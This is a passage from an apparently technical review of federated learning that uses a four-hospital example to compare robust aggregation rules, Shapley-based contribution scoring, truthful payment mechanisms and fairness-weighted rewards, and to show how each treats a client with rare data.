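Any scheme that pays more for unusual data, as FedMS does, could also pay for bad data, because bad data is unusual too. A hospital with mislabeled photographs sends an update that differs from everyone else's, and so does a free-rider that sends random numbers. A saboteur who wants the model to fail may do the same. But if the server penalizes difference instead, it also penalizes hospital D, whose labels are correct but whose patients look different. According to *ProDiGy* (2025), large differences between clients' data can resemble an attack even when every client is honest.

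### Averages that ignore outliers

With plain averaging, one client can push the shared model as far as it likes by sending a large enough update. Computer scientists call a client Byzantine if it may send anything at all, through malice or a fault, and they have devised averaging rules to limit the damage. The common rules assume $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are bad:

- The median takes the middle value of each parameter.
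- The trimmed mean drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
- Krum keeps one whole update. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest others, and it picks the update with the smallest total.

In the first round of the hospital example, a trimmed mean with $f=1$ drops D's value for the parameter, 0.2, and one of the others' values of 1.2, so the result is 1.2. The result would be the same if D had sent 0.2 because its labels were wrong, or had maliciously sent −50. The rule uses only the updates, and it is impossible to tell from them why D differs.

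A group can lose its influence without being rare. If six hospitals push a parameter up by 1 and five push it down by 1, the average change is 0.09, but the median and Krum both give 1. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give a similar example in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*.

They also trained a model on handwritten digits with 20 clients and no attackers. Each digit was scarcer than the one before, and the clients held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the median had effectively learnt only the two or three most common digits. The test set must also have been skewed, since a model that recognises only three of ten equally common digits gets at most 30% right. A model can therefore reach about 90% accuracy while failing on most classes. When the clients' data was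 IID, both rules stayed within about one percentage point of plain averaging.

How much accuracy is lost depends on the data. *Fed-Credit* (2024) ran a test without attackers on digit data divided unevenly among clients. Krum reached 85% accuracy, while the median matched plain averaging at about 96%.

### Which hospitals lose out

On real hospital data, robust rules discount the hospital whose updates lie farthest from the others', which may not be the smallest hospital. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* measured each hospital's influence on the shared model when nobody was attacking. On heart data, the median gave a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients 49% of an equal share. On skin images, it gave the largest centre, which held more than half the images, 48% of an equal share and the smallest centre over 1.5 times an equal share. Another robust rule, the geometric median, raised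 accuracy on the smallest centre's own patients from 77% to 91%. A minority-data client can therefore gain from robust averaging if its updates are small.

The shared model often performed worse. On the skin images, balanced accuracy fell from 49.6% with plain averaging to 44.3% with the median and 23.2% with Krum, although the median did slightly better than plain averaging on the heart data. The study also simulated sabotage by the largest skin centre. Robust rules that ignored hospital size lost 2.3 to 3.8 points to the attack itself and 7.5 to 10.4 points to the absence of the centre's honest data. Wrongly excluding an important hospital can therefore do more harm than a contained attack.

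There is less evidence about groups of people. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues in which standard robust methods could filter out honest clients with rare data, especially those from minority groups. Filtering clients by performance instead of distance has the same flaw, according to *RAB²-DEF* (2024), because honest clients with skewed data also perform poorly.

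Discarding outliers does not reliably stop attackers either, because an attacker can avoid looking unusual. Karimireddy and colleagues had five of 25 clients copy one honest client's update, which made that client's data look more typical than it was. When the digits were divided unevenly among clients, accuracy fell to 37% under Krum and 64% under the median, compared with 93% under plain averaging. *SpectralKrum* (2025) adds that Krum may treat an attack placed in the middle of the honest updates as their consensus.

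### Gentler rules

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server sorts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. Suppose five hospitals send 1.2, one sends 0.2, and the server forms three pairs. The pair averages are 1.2, 1.2 and 0.7, and their median is still 1.2, so bucketing does not help a single hospital like D. If two of the six send 0.2, they land in different pairs four times out of five, and the median is then 0.7. Over many rounds the result averages 0.80, close to the plain average of 0.87, whereas the median without bucketing stays at 1.2.

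Bucketing therefore helps more when several clients share the rare data than when only one client holds it. One attacker also contaminates a whole group, so tolerating $f$ attackers takes more than $2f$ groups. A federation of four hospitals is too small to use it.

Centred clipping shortens updates that are too far from a reference point without changing their direction. It lost no accuracy on the skewed digits, and on two of the three hospital datasets it came within 0.2 points of plain averaging. The Swiss hospital still had only 64% of an equal share. D is clearly better off having its update shortened than discarded.

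### High loss for different reasons

Some methods look for a signal besides loss that separates rare data from wrong labels. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the shared model has a high loss on both, so methods that favour high-loss clients amplify wrong labels, and methods that exclude those clients neglect rare data.

FedPCA adds a measure called dispersion, which needs no labels. Each client runs the shared model on its own examples, groups them by their internal representations and computes how far apart the groups lie. If the groups are well separated, the model should find the examples easy. A high loss then suggests that the labels are wrong. If the groups overlap and the loss is high, the examples are probably just unfamiliar. The server sorts clients into common, rare and mislabelled on this basis. It drops the mislabelled data, or keeps only examples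 on which the model is confident, and weights the other clients by

$$w_k \propto N_k\, e^{-q S_k}$$

where $N_k$ is the client's number of examples, $S_k$ its dispersion and $q$ a constant. With $q=1$, a client whose dispersion is lower by 1 gets 2.7 times as much weight per example. D would gain influence, though not money.

In a test on skin images, a tenth of the clients had entirely wrong labels. The table shows the model's accuracy on common or rare data, whichever was lower.

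| Method | Accuracy on the worse-served data (%) |
|---|---|
| FedAvg | 37.8 |
| Extra weight for high-loss clients | 43.4 |
| Extra weight for high-loss clients, combined with the median | 38.7 |
| FedPCA | 54.4 |

Adding the median cancelled most of the gain from the fairness method, which fits the argument that the two work against each other. But the "rare" data were ordinary images with added random noise, and dark skin may not affect dispersion in the same way. Clients also compute and report both numbers themselves, so a saboteur could report figures like those of an honest client with rare data.

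### Clusters, then a split

Cheng and colleagues address the problem through the scores. Their method, HGS-Shapley, has four steps:

1. The server compresses each client's update to 1,024 or 2,048 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between updates.
2. It clusters the clients by these compressed updates, into about $\sqrt{N}$ clusters for $N$ clients.
3. It estimates a Shapley value for each cluster from 50 random joining orders. The utility is the fall in loss on the test set.
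4. It divides each cluster's value among the members by how well their gradients align with the gradient on the test set.

If $g_i$ is client $i$'s gradient and $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on the test set, the alignment is the inner product $s_i = \langle g_i, g_{\text{val}} \rangle$. A client with zero or negative alignment gets nothing. The others share the cluster's value in proportion to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i}{\tau \lVert g_{\text{val}} \rVert}\right)$$

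With $\tau = 0.05$, as in the experiments, and a test gradient of length 1, a client whose alignment is 0.25 higher than another client's in the same cluster earns 148 times as much. Clustering stops many similar clients from each being paid for the same information, and the exponential split concentrates the money on the best-aligned members of each cluster.

In the chest X-ray test, ten of the 100 simulated hospitals were Heroes, each with exclusive access to at least one condition found in under 1% of cases. The detection measure introduced earlier is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a Hero outranks another honest client. For example, ten Heroes and 60 other honest hospitals form 600 pairs. About seven of those pairs would be in the wrong order at an AUROC of 0.988, and 210 at 0.65. For adversaries, the measure is the chance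 that an attacker scores below an honest client.

| Scoring method | Heroes (AUROC) | Adversaries (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.355 | 0.745 |
| Fed-Influence, an estimate of leave-one-out | 0.650 | 0.780 |
| GTG-Shapley | 0.795 | 0.840 |
| HGS-Shapley | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| Shapley value from 10,000 sampled orders | 0.995 | 0.990 |

The trimmed mean usually ranked Heroes below ordinary hospitals. Fed-Influence was the best method not based on Shapley values. The heavily sampled Shapley value did slightly better than the new method, HGS-Shapley, but took more than five hours per round, compared with 14 seconds for HGS-Shapley.

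In a separate test, 30% of the hospitals swapped diagnoses such as "pneumonia" and "no finding". The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, fell from 0.85 to 0.55 with plain averaging. It reached 0.71 with Krum and 0.84 with HGS-Shapley, which detected the attackers with an AUROC of 0.99. Against two kinds of attacker that knew how the method worked, its detection AUROC fell to 0.94 and 0.92.

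These results need independent replication. Two of the four authors work for FLock.io, a company that builds decentralised training systems with financial rewards. Besides the repeated figures already mentioned, the detection results for HGS-Shapley and GTG-Shapley are identical in an attack on a text model and one on a handwriting model. The description of the Heroes is also puzzling, because if ten hospitals each had a condition that no other hospital had, at least ten of the dataset's 14 labels would have to be rarer than 1%.

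### What happens when the test set lacks the rare class

HGS-Shapley relies mostly on the test set to catch attackers. When Cheng and colleagues removed the rule that gives zero to clients without positive alignment, detection fell from 0.99 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The same rule can also give D zero.

In the two-parameter example, A's gradient is (1, 0) and D's is (0, 1). If the test set contains no images of dark skin, its gradient is also (1, 0), so D's alignment is zero and D earns nothing, even though its update harms nobody.

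If 5% of the test images show dark skin, the test gradient is roughly (0.95, 0.05), and D's alignment with it is small but positive. D then keeps all of its cluster's value if it is alone there. But if D is clustered with A, the exponential split gives A more than 100 million times as much as D. This could happen in a large federation, because 100 hospitals form only ten clusters and there may be more than ten kinds of unusual hospital.

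Interference makes D's position worse. If all gradients have the same length and 5% of the test set shows dark skin, D scores zero once its gradient lies more than about 93 degrees from the majority's. With equal shares of light and dark skin, D would score zero only if the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues say the zero applies the null player axiom, but that axiom covers only clients that add nothing to any coalition, and a client can fail the alignment test and still have a positive Shapley value.

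Their experiments did not test this weakness. The server held 10% of all the data, a set they describe as representative. If the 10% rule applied to the whole collection, the server had about 22,400 X-rays, and a condition with a prevalence of 0.5% would appear in about 112 of them. Few real federations can count on the server having that many examples of a rare condition.

FLTrust, an older defence, also checks updates against the server's own data. In *Fed-Credit*'s digit test without attacks, it reached 72% accuracy, compared with about 96% for plain averaging. *Fed-Credit* attributes the gap to slow convergence, so the result is only indirect evidence that the check suppresses unusual clients.

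### Clients that inflate their scores

All these defences assume the server measures what clients really contribute. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a client can cheat when the server retrains models on different subsets of the data. The server splits each client's dataset into blocks and computes a Shapley value for every block. A client's total value is a weighted sum of the utilities of all the subsets, and some of the weights are negative.

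Suppose a client owns four of 12 data blocks. If a subset of six blocks includes three of its own, the client gains when the model trained on that subset does well, so it secretly trains on all its data. If the subset includes only one of its blocks, the client gains when the model does badly, so it trains on corrupted data. The server cannot detect either form of cheating because the data never leaves the client.

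In a test with three clients, cheating raised the attacker's Shapley value by 139% on average. The efficiency axiom fixes the total, so the other clients together lost what the attacker gained. If A did this in the hospital example and the others lost in proportion, D's payment would fall from about €4,500 to €1,600. Leave-one-out was far easier to inflate. The attacker's score rose by about 53,000%, partly because the honest score was close to zero.

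The proposed remedy, Truth-Shapley, computes each client's score only from coalitions in which every member uses its full dataset. It then divides that score among the client's blocks with a second Shapley calculation. A client can no longer gain by making a model worse, and one that believes its real data is the best it can offer maximises its expected score by being honest. Truth-Shapley is the only rule that satisfies a set of axioms adapted to clients and their blocks. The attack did not raise Truth-Shapley scores in the experiments, but this follows from the design, because the attack has no effect when a client must use its full dataset.

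Truth-Shapley uses the ordinary Shapley value between clients, so although it protects D from cheating neighbours, it leaves D's share at 4.5%. The assumption behind the honesty result can also fail for D. In the earlier example of interference, D's photographs lowered accuracy on light skin by 0.06 and D's score was about −0.003. D would then score higher if it replaced its photographs with public pictures of light skin during the retraining runs, which would give it a reason to hide the data that its patients need.

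Scores based on stored updates avoid this attack because there are no extra training runs to falsify. Clients can still distort the updates themselves.

### Charging for large updates

Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, point out that a client with unusual data has a reason to exaggerate its update, because a larger update pulls the shared model towards what suits that client. In the hospital example with equal weights, the parameter ends the round at 0.95. If D triples its change from −0.8 to −2.4, the parameter ends at 0.55, much closer to D's preferred 0.2.

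Their remedy is a payment between clients in every round. Client $i$, which sends the update $m_i$, pays

$$p_i = C\left( \lVert m_i \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \lVert m_j \rVert^2 \right)$$

where $C$ sets the size of the payments. A negative amount means that the client receives money, and the payments add up to zero. Chakarov and colleagues prove that a suitable $C$ makes nearly honest updates a client's best choice when the others are honest and the loss has a simple bowl shape. In experiments on handwriting and on Shakespeare's plays, large enough payments removed the gain from exaggerating. On tweets, exaggerating hardly paid even without them.

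Even an honest D would pay $0.60\,C$, because its change of −0.8 has a squared size of 0.64, compared with 0.04 for each of the others. A, B and C would receive $0.20\,C$ each. If D tripled its update it would pay $5.72\,C$, which deters exaggeration, but an honest D is charged only because its patients are different. The experiments could not show how this charge affects a minority-data client, because each of the three participants combined a third of a benchmark's clients. The proven limit on what a client pays rises with the differences between clients' data and falls as the number of clients grows, so it protects four hospitals less than it would a large federation.

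## Other grounds for payment: data volume, cost and effect on fairness

When 5% of the test photographs show dark skin, the accuracy-based Shapley value gives hospital D about €4,500 of a €100,000 budget. Most of the corrections described so far assume this is too little, but that depends on what the payment is for. A server could also pay for the amount of data, the cost of taking part, the benefit to other hospitals or the model's fairness.

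### Is a low score an error?

There is a good case that a small payment to a hospital with minority data is not a mistake. Average accuracy on a representative test set counts every patient equally, and a hospital that agreed to this measure before training can hardly object to a small share. Paying by contribution also gives self-interested clients a reason to do the work. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) makes this argument using clinical trials, whose data is slow and expensive to collect. Photographs of a rare patient group are also slow and expensive to collect, but an accuracy score does not account for that time or expense.

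Another answer is that the utility function is wrong, or at least that nobody can show it is right, because the learning task leaves many choices open. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) gives examples such as how to weigh false alarms against missed cases and how to treat coalitions too small to train a sensible model. These choices leave the final model unchanged but can move a lot of credit between contributors. For example, the software package opendataval by default ignores coalitions of fewer than five training examples, whatever the dataset.

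A similar cut-off could change D's pay more than fourfold. Suppose the server treats any coalition below a minimum size as an untrained model with an accuracy of zero:

| Minimum size of a coalition | Shapley value of D | Shapley value of A | D's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.285 | €4,500 |
| 200 photographs | 0.03 | 0.288 | €3,400 |
| 400 photographs | 0.173 | 0.241 | €19,300 |

With a minimum of 200, D no longer counts on its own, so it earns nothing when it joins first. With a minimum of 400, no hospital counts on its own, and whichever joins second gets credit for everything the pair achieves. The final model is the same in all three rows.

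Diehl and Wilson also show that whoever computes the scores can search, with little computation, for a defensible utility that favours chosen contributors. They studied individual data points, but a server that scores clients has the same freedom. If several utilities are equally defensible, €4,500 is not a mistake, but the server has no strong reason to insist on it.

Accuracy may also be the wrong basis for payment. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, describe two hospitals, one with less data. If it has less because it is small and poorly funded, they suggest, a reasonable goal is to bring the two hospitals' error rates close together. If it has the same resources but made less effort, it is reasonable to reward the other hospital for contributing more. On this view, the server cannot determine what D deserves from its photographs alone, because it would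 also have to know why D has so few.

### Equal shares and pay by volume

The simplest alternative is to pay every hospital €25,000. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) repeats the usual objection that equal treatment ignores what clients contribute. But one definition of contribution fairness, in *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), requires only that a client's payoff be positively related to its contribution, not strictly proportional to it. The server could meet this requirement by paying D €24,000 and the others €25,333 each.

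Equal shares can also be safer when scores are unreliable. *Federated Inference* (2026) studied clients that keep their own models and combine only their predictions. It tested reward rules that need no labelled data, such as paying for confidence or for agreement with the combined prediction. When the clients' data differed strongly, these rules could be less fair than equal shares.

If clients are paid by data volume, D receives €10,000, more than twice its accuracy-based payment. This rule needs little computation and no test set, and it lets clients predict what they will earn. But the server cannot see the photographs, so it has to trust the counts that clients report, and it pays as much for a duplicate as for a rare case. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* adds that clients with extremely large datasets, usually big corporations, can dominate training.

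Donahue and Kleinberg work out how data volume affects the errors clients get from a shared model when no money changes hands. In their model, each client wants to estimate its own average from noisy samples, and the true averages differ between clients. If the server weights clients by their number of samples, the expected squared error of client $j$ is

$$\text{err}_j = \frac{\mu}{N} + \sigma^2\, \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} n_i^2 + \big(\sum_{i \neq j} n_i\big)^2}{N^2}$$

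where $n_i$ is the number of samples client $i$ holds, $N$ is the total, $\mu$ is the noise in a sample and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the true averages differ. In the hospital example, A's error is $\mu/1000 + 0.68\,\sigma^2$ and D's is $\mu/1000 + 1.08\,\sigma^2$. D's error is at most 1.6 times A's, although strict proportionality would make it three times as high, since D has a third of A's data.

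Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if a small client does worse than proportionality in such a federation, at least one client would be better off training alone. However, their formula makes D's outcome look better than it is, because it assumes that any two clients differ by the same amount on average, whereas A, B and C are alike and D differs from all of them.

### Covering each client's costs

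A server could instead pay clients what it costs them to take part. Procaccia and colleagues propose this as a remedy for the inefficient game described at the start, in which clients choose for themselves how much data to supply. Each client first reports how its data is distributed. A planner then works out how many examples each should supply so that everyone reaches a target accuracy on its own data. Finding the cheapest such plan is computationally hard, so the planner uses an approximation whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible. Once the clients have supplied the examples, each receives

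$$p_i = c_i m_i + C_i$$

where $c_i$ is the client's cost per example, $m_i$ is the number it supplied and $C_i$ is a constant fixed in advance.

This rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no client can gain by misreporting its data, whatever the others do. Without payment, a client might misdescribe its data so that the plan gives more of the work to others. Payment covers the cost of the client's own work, so it cares only about reaching its target. The plan is guaranteed to meet that target if the client reports honestly, but may miss it otherwise.

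Procaccia and colleagues also prove that this is the only strategy-proof rule of its kind for two clients, when a client's own report affects its payment only through the planned contributions and the plans are approximate instead of optimal. The proof does not rule out other payment rules for four hospitals.

If taking part costs D €10,000, D receives €10,000 plus its constant, whether 5% or 50% of patients have dark skin. If the other hospitals have the same costs and the constants are zero, the server spends only €40,000. D's patients are also better protected than they would be if the plan aimed for average accuracy, because it must reach the target for every client. But Procaccia and colleagues assume that each client could afford to reach its target alone. A hospital with a rare patient group may never collect enough photographs to do so, which may be why it needs partners.

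The scheme generally needs outside money. The planner can recover some of it by making the constants negative, which is equivalent to charging a fixed fee. With a fee of €10,000 each, the four hospitals would fund the scheme themselves, but each would bear its own costs.

The planner must also know the costs, for example from a contract, because hospitals could exaggerate their costs if they reported them themselves. Contribution scores do not solve this problem. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) studied a data market in which sellers report their costs, and found that sellers can gain from false reports under both leave-one-out and Shapley payments.

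### Paying enough to bring everyone in

Some payment schemes aim to improve the model instead of dividing payment fairly. Luo, Feng and colleagues (*Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, 2023) object to schemes that recruit only a fixed group of valuable clients, because the model then reflects only that group's data. In their scheme, the server offers each client its own price, and the client decides how often to take part. If client $n$ holds a fraction $a_n$ of the data and takes part in a fraction $q_n$ of the rounds, the server gives its update the weight $a_n/q_n$. For example, if D holds a tenth of the photographs and takes part in half the rounds, its weight is 0.2 in those rounds and zero in the others, which averages 0.1. The expected model after each round is the same as if every client had taken part.

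The server sets the prices to get the lowest loss its budget allows. If clients care only about money, the results of Luo and colleagues imply

$$q_n^3 \propto \frac{a_n^2 G_n^2}{c_n}, \qquad \text{payment}_n = 2\, c_n q_n^2$$

where $G_n$ is an upper bound on the size of the client's gradients and $c_n$ sets its costs. Suppose the four hospitals have equal costs. If D's gradients are no larger than the others', D receives €7,200 of the €100,000. If they are four times as large, as D's parameter change was in the first round of training, D receives €32,800 and the others €22,400 each. Large updates thus raise D's pay here, and no test set is involved.

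The unbiased model still minimises the average loss over all photographs, so photographs of dark skin get only a tenth of the weight. The server also pays less to a client that values the model for its own use, and may even charge it. If D needs the shared model more than A does because D has so little data, D could end up paying to take part. The server also needs to know each client's costs and how much the client values the model, and it estimates $G_n$ from figures that clients report and could inflate.

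Luo and colleagues tested the scheme on 40 small computers, using a simple linear classifier. On handwritten digits, the classifier reached the target accuracy in 411 seconds under the scheme, compared with 1,096 when prices were based on data size and 1,767 when all prices were equal. The gains were smaller on a set of handwritten letters and on artificial data. They did not report accuracy by class.

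*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to try to keep clients without paying them. Each client tells the server how the model's accuracy on the client's data would change with the client's weight in the average, and the lowest accuracy the client would accept. The server then looks for weights that keep clients above their minimum. The weights it considers for each of $N$ clients average $1/N$, so D's weight would average 0.25, compared with 0.1 under FedAvg.

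In the simulations, clients rejected any shared model that did worse on their data than their own. With the new method, 51–54% took part, compared with less than 12% under FedAvg on two sets of colour photographs. Accuracy on one split of CIFAR-10 was 67%, against 17% for FedAvg and 48% for a version of FedAvg in which participation was compulsory for the first five rounds. Yashwanth and colleagues accept some bias in the model to keep clients, and they assume that clients report their minimum honestly. D would gain influence from this method but would still have to cover its own costs.

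### Paying for what other hospitals gain

From an economic perspective, payment for D's photographs could depend on who benefits from them. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares two ways of moving money between clients when each client's payoff is the model's accuracy on its own task. In the first, each client ends up with its Shapley share of everyone's combined payoff, receiving money if its own payoff is below that share and paying if it is above.

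This rule can make D pay for help it did not need. In the earlier variant, a model trained only on light skin recognises half the lesions on dark skin, and adding D's photographs raises that to 0.8. D would also reach 0.8 alone, but its Shapley share is only 0.425, so it must hand over the equivalent of 0.375 in accuracy and would do better to train alone. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the rule leaves no client worse off than training alone when clients have equally useful data and equal costs, but they also found cases with differing data where a client ends up worse off.

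They propose adapting the Externality mechanism, a rule from the economics of public goods. It reimburses each client's costs and taxes it on what it gains. At the outcome with the highest total welfare, their formula simplifies to

$$p_i = s_i \sum_{k \neq i} w_{ki}\, g_k \;-\; g_i \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, s_j$$

where $s_i$ is the number of examples client $i$ supplies, $w_{ki}$ is how useful they are to client $k$, and $g_k$ is what client $k$ would gain from a little more useful data. Each client is in effect selling data to the others and buying theirs.

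D would earn nothing this way, because A, B and C have no dark-skinned patients. It would also pay for whatever it learnt from the other clients' photographs. The proofs do not cover D's case, since they require at least three clients to benefit from each client's data. If A, B and C began to treat dark-skinned patients, D's photographs would become valuable to them and D would be paid.

The Externality mechanism maximises total welfare, and it leaves no client worse off than if it trained alone, as long as no client's data harms another. Under the Shapley rule, clients supply more data than is worthwhile, because the rule averages each client's contribution over coalitions that include small ones, where extra data helps most. But the Externality mechanism can give clients very different amounts from their Shapley shares. In one simulated federation of three clients, one got 3.4 times its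 share and another 0.68 times.

If a client's data harms the others on balance, the Externality mechanism leaves that client worse off than if it had trained alone. Alkarmi and colleagues consider this correct because such a client should not be encouraged to join. But D is such a client if its photographs lower accuracy on light skin. Total welfare is summed over hospitals rather than test photographs, so small losses at three hospitals can still outweigh what D's patients gain.

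### Paying for fairness

If the federation wants a model that treats patients equally, it could pay for that directly. Suppose the server scores fairness as 1 minus the gap between accuracy on light and dark skin. D's Shapley value is then 0.30 and A's is −0.13, because D mostly narrows the gap and the others mostly widen it. But an untrained model that gets everything wrong has no gap and scores a perfect 1, while the full model scores 0.9. The four hospitals would have a total of −0.1 to share, so the server has to combine fairness with accuracy:

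| Weight on fairness | Combined score of D | Combined score of A | D's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.285 | €4,500 |
| 20% | 0.092 | 0.201 | €13,200 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.076 | €42,800 |

The fairness score matters for payment only if it ranks clients differently from accuracy. Pejo tested this by scoring each client on its contribution to four properties of the shared model:

- Accuracy on the test set.
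- Fairness, as demographic parity. The score is 1 minus the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts a given outcome.
- Noise tolerance, the share of predictions that stay the same after the server adds random noise to the inputs.
- Attack resistance, the share of correct predictions that survive small changes designed to cause mistakes.

The data were census records for predicting income, CIFAR-10 photographs and film reviews. Each federation had 4 or 20 clients, with either similar or uneven data. Pejo trained for ten rounds, left the first out of the scores because it would have dominated them, and repeated every experiment five times. The two groups in the census records were men and women. For the photographs, he made an artificial group by turning 5% of the images in each class grey. The film reviews had no groups, so they had no fairness score.

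The table gives the rank correlation between clients' accuracy scores and their other scores when data were uneven, using GTG-Shapley.

| Dataset | Clients | Fairness | Noise tolerance | Attack resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 4 | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Census | 20 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | −0.10 | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Film reviews | 4 | – | 0.31 | 0.24 |
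| Film reviews | 20 | – | −0.02 | −0.01 |

When the runs with similar data were included, the correlations between accuracy and fairness ranged from −0.16 to 0.01. With leave-one-out scores, they ranged from −0.21 to 0.06. The correlations between noise tolerance and attack resistance were above 0.5. Pejo concludes that no single score is enough, and that rewards based only on accuracy may penalise clients that are needed to make the model trustworthy.

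The results fit this conclusion but do not establish it firmly. Pejo describes most of the correlations as below 0.1 in size, but 11 of the 32 from GTG-Shapley are larger. If the rankings were unrelated and each of the five repetitions gave one correlation, the average would typically be about 0.26 from zero by chance with four clients, and about 0.1 with 20. The 20-client results therefore make a strong link between accuracy and fairness scores unlikely, but the four-client results are weak evidence either way. Correlations near zero are also expected when clients have similar data, because the clients then differ mainly by chance.

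There was also little change in fairness for the scores to divide among the clients. On the photographs, the model was almost perfectly fair throughout, because the grey images were spread evenly across the classes. On the census records, the model learnt most of the task in the first round, which the scores leave out. Unlike D, no client in the experiments held all the data from a group.

Demographic parity is also a poor measure of accuracy on the minority. Suppose 20% of the lesions on light skin are malignant, but only 5% of those on dark skin. A model that diagnoses every lesion correctly has a parity score of 0.85. A model that flags 20% of the lesions in each group as malignant scores a perfect 1, even though it wrongly flags at least 15% of those on dark skin. A client that made the diagnoses more accurate could lower the parity score and be paid less as a result. Pejo expects a different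 definition of fairness to change the clients' scores.

### Who sets the weights

A server with several scores needs a rule for combining them. Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025), in *MURIM*, pay client $i$

$$I_i = a\,C_i + \frac{b}{L_i} + c\,R_i$$

where $C_i$ is its contribution, $L_i$ is the time it takes to respond and $R_i$ rises with its reliability. They do not report the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, although these decide how much a slow hospital with rare data earns compared with a fast one with common data.

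The contribution term is the size of the client's update times the square of its cosine with the shared update, keeping the cosine's sign. In the earlier two-parameter example, with a plain average, A would score 0.9 and D 0.1. The server also gives unusual updates more weight in the average, which could raise D's weight to as much as a half. At that weight, A and D would score the same if the cosine were measured against the reweighted average, but the definition does not specify which average to use.

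The reliability test could reduce D's payment more. If a client's contribution is far from the middle half of all contributions, the server takes this as a sign that the client has broken the rules on privacy noise. If 19 of 20 hospitals send the same update, the middle half has no spread, so D fails the test if its contribution differs at all, even if it followed the rules.

In a test with 100 clients, ten of which misreported, the system removed all ten and no honest clients when the clients' data were similar. With uneven census data, the strictest threshold removed all ten and an average of ten honest clients. The loosest removed no honest clients but missed an average of 1.4 of the ten. Madabushi and colleagues do not say which honest clients were removed, though a test for outliers is most likely to catch those with unusual data. They claim to improve fairness metrics by up to 18%,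 but none of the four metrics they list for the experiments measures fairness.

Whoever chooses the weights also decides how the money is divided. In the hospital example, raising the weight on fairness from zero to 20% gives D another €8,700 and costs A, B and C about €2,900 each. If the hospitals voted with only their budgets in mind, the increase would lose by three to one. If the server's operator chose, it could search for weights that favour its preferred partners, as Diehl and Wilson warn. Fixing the weights before training makes this harder, but the hospitals could still guess which weights suit them, because each knows its own patients.
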